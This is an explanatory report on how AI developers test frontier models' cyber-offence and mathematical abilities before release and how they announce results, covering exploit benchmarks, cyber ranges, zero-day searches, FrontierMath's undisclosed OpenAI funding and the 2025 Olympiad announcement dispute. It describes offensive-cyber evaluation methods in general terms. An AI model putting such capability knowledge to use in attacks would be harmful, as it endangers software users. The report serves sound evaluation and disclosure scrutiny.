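# How AI Developers Test Cyber and Mathematical Ability Before Release, and How They Announce the Results

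## How developers test cyber and mathematical ability before release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, put each new model through a long series of tests, called pre-release evaluations, before offering it to customers. Outsiders cannot repeat the results because they cannot use an unreleased model. The public learns the results from what the company discloses, which may be in a technical document, a launch post, a remark on a press call or an employee's message on social media.

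In these announcements, developers give special treatment to cyber skill (the ability to find and exploit software flaws) and advanced mathematics.

Developers test cyber skill before release because it is dangerous. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to measured levels of ability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. Mathematics is not among them, so mathematical ability alone does not trigger a safeguard under that policy. Developers publish mathematical results mainly as a showcase, because the problems are famous and other people can often check the answers.

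A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, and publishing it harms nobody. A working attack on a web browser is dangerous until the flaw is fixed, so a developer has good reason to withhold the details. As a result, outsiders tend to have little evidence to examine for the most alarming cyber claims.

### Cyber tests, from puzzles to real software

Capture-the-flag puzzles are the least realistic kind of cyber test and among the cheapest to run. The tester plants a weakness in a small system and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind it. A model solves the puzzle by retrieving the flag, which a program can check at once. A good score shows that the model can use particular techniques, but is far from showing that it could carry out an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, explains in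 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even its expert-level puzzles test single skills, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts weeks. Unlike real software, a puzzle is also guaranteed to have a solution.

Testers can make a test more realistic by asking a model to rediscover a known flaw in real software. SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), contains 183 such flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the components that run web page code in Chrome and Firefox. The model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs that input on the vulnerable, repaired and newest versions of the software to check whether the model triggered the intended flaw or a different one. Success shows that a model can search a large, messy body of code, but triggering a flaw may only crash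 the program without giving an attacker control of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, reports that the public grader could not accurately trace an input to its cause. This limited the attainable score, and OpenAI added an AI agent to audit each solution.

The next kind of test measures whether a model can produce an exploit, which is a working way to make use of a flaw. ExploitGym has 869 challenges based on known flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 and in the core of the Linux operating system. The model starts with the source materials, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. OpenAI counts a success only if the model then retrieves a flag from the target and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw and no shortcut. OpenAI gives no credit for partial progress, while ExploitBench, a similar benchmark confined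 to V8, gives credit for intermediate stages, so scores on the two can't be compared directly. These tests are relevant to a common danger, because many machines run software with known flaws that could be fixed by an update nobody has installed. They don't show whether the model could have found the flaw by itself.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. Ranges test skills that the puzzles omit, such as planning and recovering from dead ends, but they usually lack active defenders. The ranges that AISI used for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had none, and they did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore took success on a range to show only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. It remained unknown whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

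The most realistic test asks a model to find zero-days in current software, which are flaws unknown to the people who maintain it. There is no answer key, so human experts have to confirm each find. When OpenAI ran this test on Astra, it gave the model a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. Its experts monitored the model for safety and validated its results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. A confirmed zero-day is strong evidence of ability, because a model is unlikely to have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. A failure is much weaker evidence of inability, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, and a longer search might have found one.

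A developer whose model succeeds in such a test also has an obligation to report the flaws it finds. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maintainer about a flaw privately and publishes details only after a fix. Many security researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, so that maintainers cannot ignore reports indefinitely. OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to the maintainers and withheld the product names, configurations and methods. It also withholds details of Sandbox Bench, an internal benchmark of 22 challenges, because all but one of the flaws it uses are zero-days. This practice protects users, but it also means that a developer can announce a discovery months before anyone outside can examine it.

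### Mathematical tests, from answer keys to open problems

Mathematical tests fall along a similar scale, with answer-only benchmarks at the bottom. The solution to each problem is a number or a formula, so a program can mark the model's answer easily and without bias by comparing it with the key. The best known is FrontierMath, a set of problems that reach research level. However, a model can reach the right answer through a bad argument. It may work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and guess the rest, and it will score the same as if it had a proof.

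Competition problems close that gap because they require a full proof. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school pupils, sets six problems worth seven points each, and human markers read every line of the argument. Because the problems are new each year, a model that attempts them straight away cannot have seen solutions. But six problems are a small sample, and a single one can decide which medal a contestant receives. The choice of markers also matters, because a contest's own markers have less at stake than markers hired by the developer. The problems are hard, but they are meant for talented teenagers to solve in a few hours, and the people who set them already know that a short solution exists.

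Research mathematicians can supply harder test questions from their own research, using problems they have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. Answering these questions is close to what a working mathematician does, and the author of each question knows what a correct proof must contain. However, such questions are scarce, and only a handful of specialists may be able to mark the answers. Each question can be used only once, because its solution will soon be public.

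Open problems have no known answer. In the launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave an example about prime numbers, the whole numbers greater than one that are divisible only by themselves and one. For more than a decade, the best result had been that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. OpenAI published the proof, so any specialist could check it.

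A solved open problem is the most persuasive evidence of mathematical ability, but also the hardest to turn into a measurement. A benchmark score shows how many problems a model solved out of a known total. When developers announce that a model has settled an open question, they usually do not report how many problems they tried, so a reader cannot tell whether it was three or three thousand. If they say the model "helped", it is also unclear how much of the work people did. Sometimes the literature turns out to contain a forgotten solution, so the result is not new.

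### What can distort a score

The most familiar distortion is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes old contest problems and software flaws with their solutions, so a contaminated score measures memory as well as skill. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a flaw from 2023, which the model failed to exploit. Astra then recalled a different flaw, made public in 2024, and exploited that instead. OpenAI warned that contamination might have inflated the model's perfect score on the benchmark.

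One remedy is to use fresh material, such as flaws that became public after the training data ends. Another is to write the test in private. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, takes all 262 of its tasks from 19 unpublished programs. A third is a holdout set, a group of questions that an independent body keeps from the developer. If a model does much worse on the holdout than on the questions its developer could see, the higher score is suspect. A holdout loses its value once it leaks, and running it on the developer's servers exposes the questions unless both sides have agreed on safeguards.

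The harness, which is the set of tools, prompts and software around a model during a test, matters almost as much as the model. It determines, for instance, whether the model can run code, how many turns it may take and when it must stop. OpenAI explains in a footnote to the Astra launch post that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a benchmark of recent flaws under a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

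A larger computing budget can also raise a model's score. Testers set this budget by limiting the number of tokens, the small units of text that models process, that a model may use on a task. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. For this reason, OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, that it treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also says in the framework that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability. But if a low score is only a lower bound, it can rule out very little until the testers have tried hard to raise it.

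Developers often switch off the filters and refusals that customers will encounter so they can test what a model is capable of. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench and ExploitGym without production safeguards, but the version generally available at launch refused to write exploits at all. A high cyber score on such a test therefore shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards or had special permission.

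Finally, tests become less useful as models improve. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test as saturated, meaning that strong models all score close to the maximum. Such a test no longer separates models, because two systems of very different strength can both get everything right. The few remaining errors may come from faulty questions, and a gap of one or two points may be chance.

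Saturation also makes developers rely more on judgement and less on measurement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic's assessments of its models' biology and AI research skills have drifted "from formal tests to what are largely vibe checks", because the models keep saturating the formal tests. Harder cyber tests remain, but most of them are the zero-day searches, which also depend on expert judgement.

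### What a Lean check establishes

Long proofs are slow to check by hand, and an AI system can produce them faster than mathematicians can read them. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do the checking. Somebody first writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, along with definitions of everything it mentions. A person or an AI system then writes the proof in the same language. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. Translating ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean is called formalisation.

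If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks. People still have to verify two things.

The first check is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem. Take the result that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. A natural way to write it in Lean is that for every number N, there are two different primes larger than N that lie at most 186 apart. Suppose the translator forgets the words "larger than N". The primes 3 and 5 then satisfy the statement for every N, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of a triviality. Definitions can contain the same kind of mistake, and some of Lean's conventions surprise newcomers (a number divided by zero gives zero, for example). A reader therefore has to check the statement and each definition behind it but can skip the proof,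 which saves a great deal of work when the proof is many thousands of lines long.

The second is whether the checker is sound. The kernel is a program, and programmers have found and fixed bugs in proof checkers. Its developers keep it small so that others can inspect it, and readers can also run the proof through a second checker written by different people. A file can also add an axiom that assumes what it is supposed to prove, or contain the placeholder "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and either will appear in that list.

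Novelty and credit lie outside the check altogether. Lean will accept a correct proof of a theorem that somebody published in 1950.

### The High and Critical thresholds

Safety policies impose duties on developers based on cyber results. A model reaches High, one of OpenAI's two thresholds, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating either "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A hardened target is one with strong protections.

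There are also two ways for a model to reach Critical, the top level. The first is to find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", using suitable tools but no human help. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a general goal.

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The duties begin during development for a model that reaches Critical, and the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework is meant for very large harms, defined by OpenAI as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

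Neither definition contains a test score, so OpenAI's staff have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system must be. Two careful people could disagree about the same results. In August 2026 the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, but it used the same two-part definition of Critical when it released Astra the following month.

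Other developers set their thresholds differently. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The nearest equivalent is in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with Californian law. It sorts models into tiers for cyber offence and other risks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, one of which concerns the help a model gives people carrying out high-impact cyberattacks. Despite the shared word "critical", these levels do not match OpenAI's top level, and one company's rating cannot be converted into another's.

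### From internal result to public claim

Developers get their first cyber results from internal tests, sometimes on a version of the model that is still in training. If a result is high enough, the developer decides whether the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI makes this decision internally. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

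Developers also use outside testers, such as AISI, a government body, and Irregular, a private security laboratory. Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI and published its own account in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Outside testers can catch errors and use tasks the developer has never seen, but they depend on the developer for access to the model.

The developer then has to decide who may use the model. With staged access, the developer gives the model, or its strongest functions, to vetted users first and to everyone else later, if at all. Anthropic did this by releasing one model in two forms, according to their system card. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. The heading "Fable" in OpenAI's launch post for Astra can mislead,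 because the ExploitGym scores under it come from Mythos, as a footnote explains.

A system card sets out a developer's account of a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. It is usually the fullest account available, and developers sometimes correct it after publication. Anthropic revised its card for Claude Mythos Preview so that its description of an outside research group's findings matched the group's latest report. In the Astra card's dated change log, OpenAI records, among other changes, that it replaced some health scores because it had configured the test wrongly. Anyone who quotes a card should therefore note which version they read.

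The launch post reaches far more people. It is an advertisement as well as a report, and the test conditions tend to be less prominent than the scores. In OpenAI's post for Astra, the perfect ExploitBench score appears in the second paragraph, the concern about contamination much further down, and the effect of the turn limit in one of 17 footnotes.

Developers do not always follow this order. They may announce a threshold decision weeks before the system card exists, or describe a model they do not plan to sell. They often skip the middle stages for mathematical results, because no threshold applies to them, and can go from an internal run to a public post in a day.

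Readers can judge any of these announcements by when it was made, what it left out and whether it was right. An early warning gives software maintainers and governments time to prepare, but it rests on unfinished tests that nobody else can repeat. A developer has good reason to stay silent about an unfixed flaw, but readers need to know about failed attempts, the amount of human help and any financial tie to the maker of the test. Whether the claim was right may become clear only later, through a published proof, a software fix or an outsider's test. That check has to cover the claim's wording as well as its number, because a model can match its reported benchmark score and still lack the ability described in the headline.

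## OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath and the undisclosed funding

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, published the FrontierMath benchmark on 7 November 2024. Leading models were scoring close to the maximum on older mathematical tests, and Epoch wanted problems that would separate them again. It worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write original, unpublished problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and called them extremely difficult, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Tao thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

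The core set had 300 problems in three tiers. Tier 1 problems were about as hard as difficult undergraduate exercises or olympiad questions, Tier 2 problems were at the level of an advanced graduate student, and Tier 3 problems resembled the exploratory problems that doctoral students meet early in their research. Under the settings in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

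On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that outsiders could not yet use, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The previous best was 2%. On the same day Epoch posted the fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, which added the sentence "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. Readers could not tell from this whether OpenAI had given money, advice or computing time, and they had no way of knowing that the company also had most of the questions and answers.

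More details about OpenAI's involvement came out in January 2025. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about it, even after the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

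### What the contract allowed

The fullest account of the deal is Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions of all of them except a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive the statements only. Epoch was still finalising that holdout when it published the clarification. It was free to test any company's models on the benchmark and to publish the results, but it could not give the questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. (Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for an earlier pilot.)

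Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI, which reported the record score, therefore controlled when readers learned of its commercial relationship with the test's maker.

By Epoch's own account, the contract did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for their work, but Epoch told only some of them, without naming the company. It conceded that its communication "should have been more systematic and transparent", and that when it announced the partnership in December it had not explained who owned the problems or who could see them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch told critics that the institute should have pushed harder for the right to be open, especially with the mathematicians. Epoch promised to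 tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. By then, OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems.

### Funding, access and training

Critics often treated three complaints as one: that OpenAI had secretly funded the benchmark, had access to the questions, and might have trained its models on them. The evidence differs greatly from one complaint to the next.

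Epoch confirmed the undisclosed funding. Hiding it most directly wronged the contributors, some of whom might have refused to write problems for an AI company. It also misled readers, who thought the developers had no part in FrontierMath. But it does not directly show whether o3 solved a quarter of the problems.

Epoch also confirmed that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, which matters even if OpenAI never trained on the questions. A developer that has a benchmark in-house can run it on one experimental model after another and keep the changes that raise the score, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 in any way, but outsiders could not check this. Access also let OpenAI run the test itself and announce a score that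 Epoch had not reproduced.

The most serious charge is that OpenAI trained on the questions, and nobody has published evidence that it did. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do so. When critics urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing, one contributor doubted that this would help much, because outsiders could not verify compliance and developers sometimes train on test material without noticing. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Epoch was still developing it, so the set was not available to check the record score when OpenAI announced it.

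Better evidence came later, when Epoch could compare scores on the problems OpenAI had with scores on the ones it didn't. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch set stricter terms for Tier 4, the harder set it added in 2025. OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems in that tier, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20. Withholding both makes a stronger holdout, because a company with only a problem's statement could still pay a mathematician to solve it.

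Epoch AI reported the split for three OpenAI models. The GPT-5 Pro figures, from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, count every problem the model solved in at least one of two runs. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | Solved, of problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Solved, of held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
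| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did worse on the problems OpenAI had, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro run that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". On the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems OpenAI had, which could suggest contamination, but Epoch found that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap was statistically significant.

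The comparison could miss a modest advantage from access if the held-out Tier 4 problems were easier than the others. Running a competitor's model on both groups would show whether they were equally hard. The tested models also came after o3, so the results make training on the benchmark look less likely as a general practice but don't establish what happened in 2024.

### Epoch's test of the released o3

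OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025. When Epoch tested the released model, it solved about 10% of the problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

Some of that gap was already visible in OpenAI's announcement. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer pointed out that OpenAI had given two scores for o3 and two for the smaller o3-mini. For each model, one score was 10% or lower and the other was 25% or higher, and the higher o3 score became the headline.

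Epoch suggested several reasons why its result might differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or allowed the model more computing time. The two may also have used different sets of problems, since an early version of the benchmark from November 2024 had 180 problems and Epoch used 290.

The change in the problem set cannot be the whole explanation. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the 180 are all among the later 290, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every added problem would still score about 16%.

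The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate benchmark of abstract puzzles, had tested o3 before its release. It wrote that the public o3 "is a different model" tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested.

Computing power probably accounts for much of the rest. Glazer had the written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini and said that it was extremely long and that the model used the extra room to catch many of its own errors. Epoch's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. Glazer did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher figure, but said one possibility was majority voting, in which the tester runs a model many times on the same problem and submits the most common answer. Glazer was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from the model.

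The 25.2% score OpenAI reported may well have been accurate for the system it tested. But customers never received that system, so outsiders could not repeat the result. A reader who assumed the score applied to the coming product would have expected more than twice the score Epoch measured.

### Errors in the answer key

For more than a year, published FrontierMath scores relied on an answer key with far more mistakes than Epoch AI's estimate of about 1 problem in 20, which came from second reviews of a random sample. According to henry's QbitAI report, OpenAI noticed during its own testing that errors were more common than expected, and Epoch then began an independent audit. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal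 errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid.

Epoch released the corrected benchmark, version 2, on 12 June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the old version had 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4, plus 12 public examples. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. The new version has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve are public, including two in Tier 4.

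A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so the old scores probably understate what the models could do. The errors may also have distorted forecasts. After the release of GPT-5, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled well over a hundred runs of different models and estimated that the share of problems they solved between them would level off below 70%. If about a third of the problems were faulty, those faults may partly explain the ceiling.

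The mistakes can also be used to look for memorisation. A model that had memorised the old answers would have repeated the wrong ones, which a model solving the problems itself would rarely produce. A useful test would be to compare how often OpenAI's models and a competitor's matched the faulty answers.

Because of its ownership, OpenAI could compare its models' answers with most of the official solutions, which no other developer could do. Finding the errors improved the benchmark for everyone, but OpenAI also had the most to gain from corrections to problems on which its own models had lost marks. Epoch limited the risk of biased corrections by reviewing all four tiers and including a competitor's model in the screening. Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but also excludes readers who might have found its mistakes sooner.

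### GPT-6 Astra and the end of Tier 4

Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. Each spent weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program could check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% in a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. Epoch then repaired or removed more than a third of the problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the corrected version. That score is not directly comparable with GPT-5.4 Pro's.

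In its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model "saturates" Tier 4 with a score of 98%. A table in the same post gives the score as 97.6%. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) listed this among three perfect scores, although it also quoted the 98%. The tier has 41 private problems, and 40 correct answers would round to 97.6%.

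Epoch counts a problem as solved if any model has ever answered it correctly in any run, so a combined total of 100% does not mean that one model got a perfect score. Astra brought the Tier 4 total to 100% by solving the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

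Some earlier successes were less convincing. When GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed. Epoch allows models to search the web, so this was within the rules, but the problem ended up testing a different skill from the one its author had in mind.

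The best evidence that OpenAI's access was not decisive for Astra's score is the performance of Anthropic's models. OpenAI has exclusive access to its part of the benchmark, yet its own table lists Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% each, or 36 of 41 problems. (The QbitAI report lists Fable 5 at 90.2%, one problem higher.) A developer without the answers can therefore solve most of the problems, and Astra's lead of four problems is small enough to be chance.

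Such a high score also leaves little room for a poor result on the held-out problems. Epoch held out 20 Tier 4 problems under version 1 and later removed 7 from the whole tier. If Epoch kept the same division, at least 13 held-out problems remain. If Astra attempted all 41 problems and missed one, it solved at least 12 of those 13.

Both calculations rest on assumptions that would be unnecessary if OpenAI had published the held-out score separately, but the launch post gives only a single figure. OpenAI states that its evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort setting, and that it ran its models in its research environment or through its commercial interface. OpenAI has probably also had some access to the held-out questions. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the problem statements passed through OpenAI's servers, though the solutions did not.

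This evidence makes it very likely that Astra can find the right answer to nearly any problem of this kind. The score is much weaker evidence that Astra is better than its closest competitors, and it cannot show whether Astra could have proved its answers.

On the benchmark's results pages, Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. It has also built a test that has no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four systems solved none. Because the list was fixed in advance, readers can see the failures as well as the successes.

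Astra did better on research questions that people had already answered. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymised answers. Astra answered seven correctly, at a total cost of $36. The reviewers found that Astra cited earlier work adequately in only four of its ten solutions. FrontierMath's grading program cannot detect inadequate citations.

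## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and the request to wait a week

Unlike FrontierMath, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires full proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The organisers had asked the companies working with them to wait about a week after the closing ceremony before announcing results. OpenAI, which was not working with them, posted its result on the day of the ceremony.

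### From 19 to 28 July

The 2025 contest took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast, and for the first time the organisers invited some AI companies to a fringe event. The companies also tested closed models privately on the year's problems. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI who quoted people at the event, wrote that the cooperating companies met IMO officials on 16 July and agreed not to announce anything before 28 July, nine days after the closing ceremony.

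On Saturday 19 July the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced the company's score on X. Google DeepMind had prepared its announcement for the agreed date but brought it forward to Monday 21 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025). Harmonic, a start-up whose model writes proofs in Lean, kept its announcement scheduled for 28 July.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the IMO's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). He gave no date for the end of the wait, and added that DeepMind now had permission to publish. Google's announcement included a quotation from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, so the organisers evidently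 accepted the earlier publication date.

### When OpenAI posted, and what it had been told

Samin said a coordinator, one of the officials who mark the students' scripts, had told him OpenAI announced its result before the closing ceremony. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company posted at about 6 p.m. local time, after the ceremony ended.

Brown's version is probably right. The identification number of a post on X encodes when it was created, and Wei's corresponds to 5:50 p.m. in Queensland. A volunteer grader who was there wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that the post appeared within an hour of the students receiving their medals. In Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, the coordinator Joseph Myers wrote that it appeared before the closing party. Myers also called such early announcements "rude and inappropriate", the same words Samin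 attributed to his coordinator, so Samin may have turned "before the closing party" into "before the closing ceremony".

Brown's account of OpenAI's contact with the organisers changed slightly. At first he wrote that OpenAI's only contact with the IMO was when he told one organiser about the post beforehand. Later he described this person as a board member, and said the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to invite it to a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI had declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and according to Brown nobody had offered it a version that allowed those. In both accounts, the organiser asked OpenAI to wait until the ceremony was over, and it did. Brown said nobody had asked for a longer delay.

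Myers's account does not contradict this. He had spoken to the IMO's Secretary General, Ria van Huffel, at the party, and with her agreement he reported the general feeling among the jury and coordinators. The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week. Myers did not say that anyone had told OpenAI this, and he made clear that he was not speaking for the board.

It is hard to argue that the request bound OpenAI. Embargoes usually rest on an exchange, in which a journalist, for example, sees a document early and promises not to publish until a set time. The cooperating companies received official marking in return for waiting, but OpenAI received nothing and made no promise. Even the participants' duties were loose, because no formal agreements or regulations governed the companies' participation, as another coordinator wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*.

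The complaint about courtesy is stronger. OpenAI knew that the IMO was working with AI companies and could have asked what the others had agreed to. Someone involved told Samin that OpenAI could probably have joined the 16 July meeting if it had expressed interest in advance. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, blames the early post for drawing press coverage away from the students and for setting off a rush among competitors. At the dinner after the ceremony, employees of another AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

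There was also a scientific reason to wait. In late June, before the contest, Myers had warned that a company in a hurry could publish while many of the people best placed to comment were still busy at the IMO or travelling home. The arrangement could not stop a company outside it from getting the first headlines while its competitors kept their word. The same pressure to announce before a rival later arose in research mathematics, over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

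### Who marked the proofs

IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions, and Dolinar confirmed the score of 35. The Independent quotes him as saying that the graders found the proofs "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Three former IMO medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs independently, then agreed on every score. Thang Luong of DeepMind objected that they had not followed the official marking guidelines (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*). The IMO keeps its mark schemes confidential, so the medallists could hardly have followed them.

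Mark schemes matter most for incomplete work, where markers have to decide how many points a partial argument deserves. A complete proof gets seven points under any sensible scheme. But OpenAI's score was exactly at the gold cutoff, so if a coordinator had deducted one point for a gap or an unclear step, the total would have fallen to 34 and the medal to silver. OpenAI's proofs were also written in clipped, often ungrammatical sentences, and one participant in Jiang's thread complained that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was.

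Both companies published their solutions, which did more than either set of markers to settle whether the proofs were correct. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI found no logical gaps in either company's five solutions. OpenAI's proofs therefore very likely deserved their marks, although the IMO never confirmed this.

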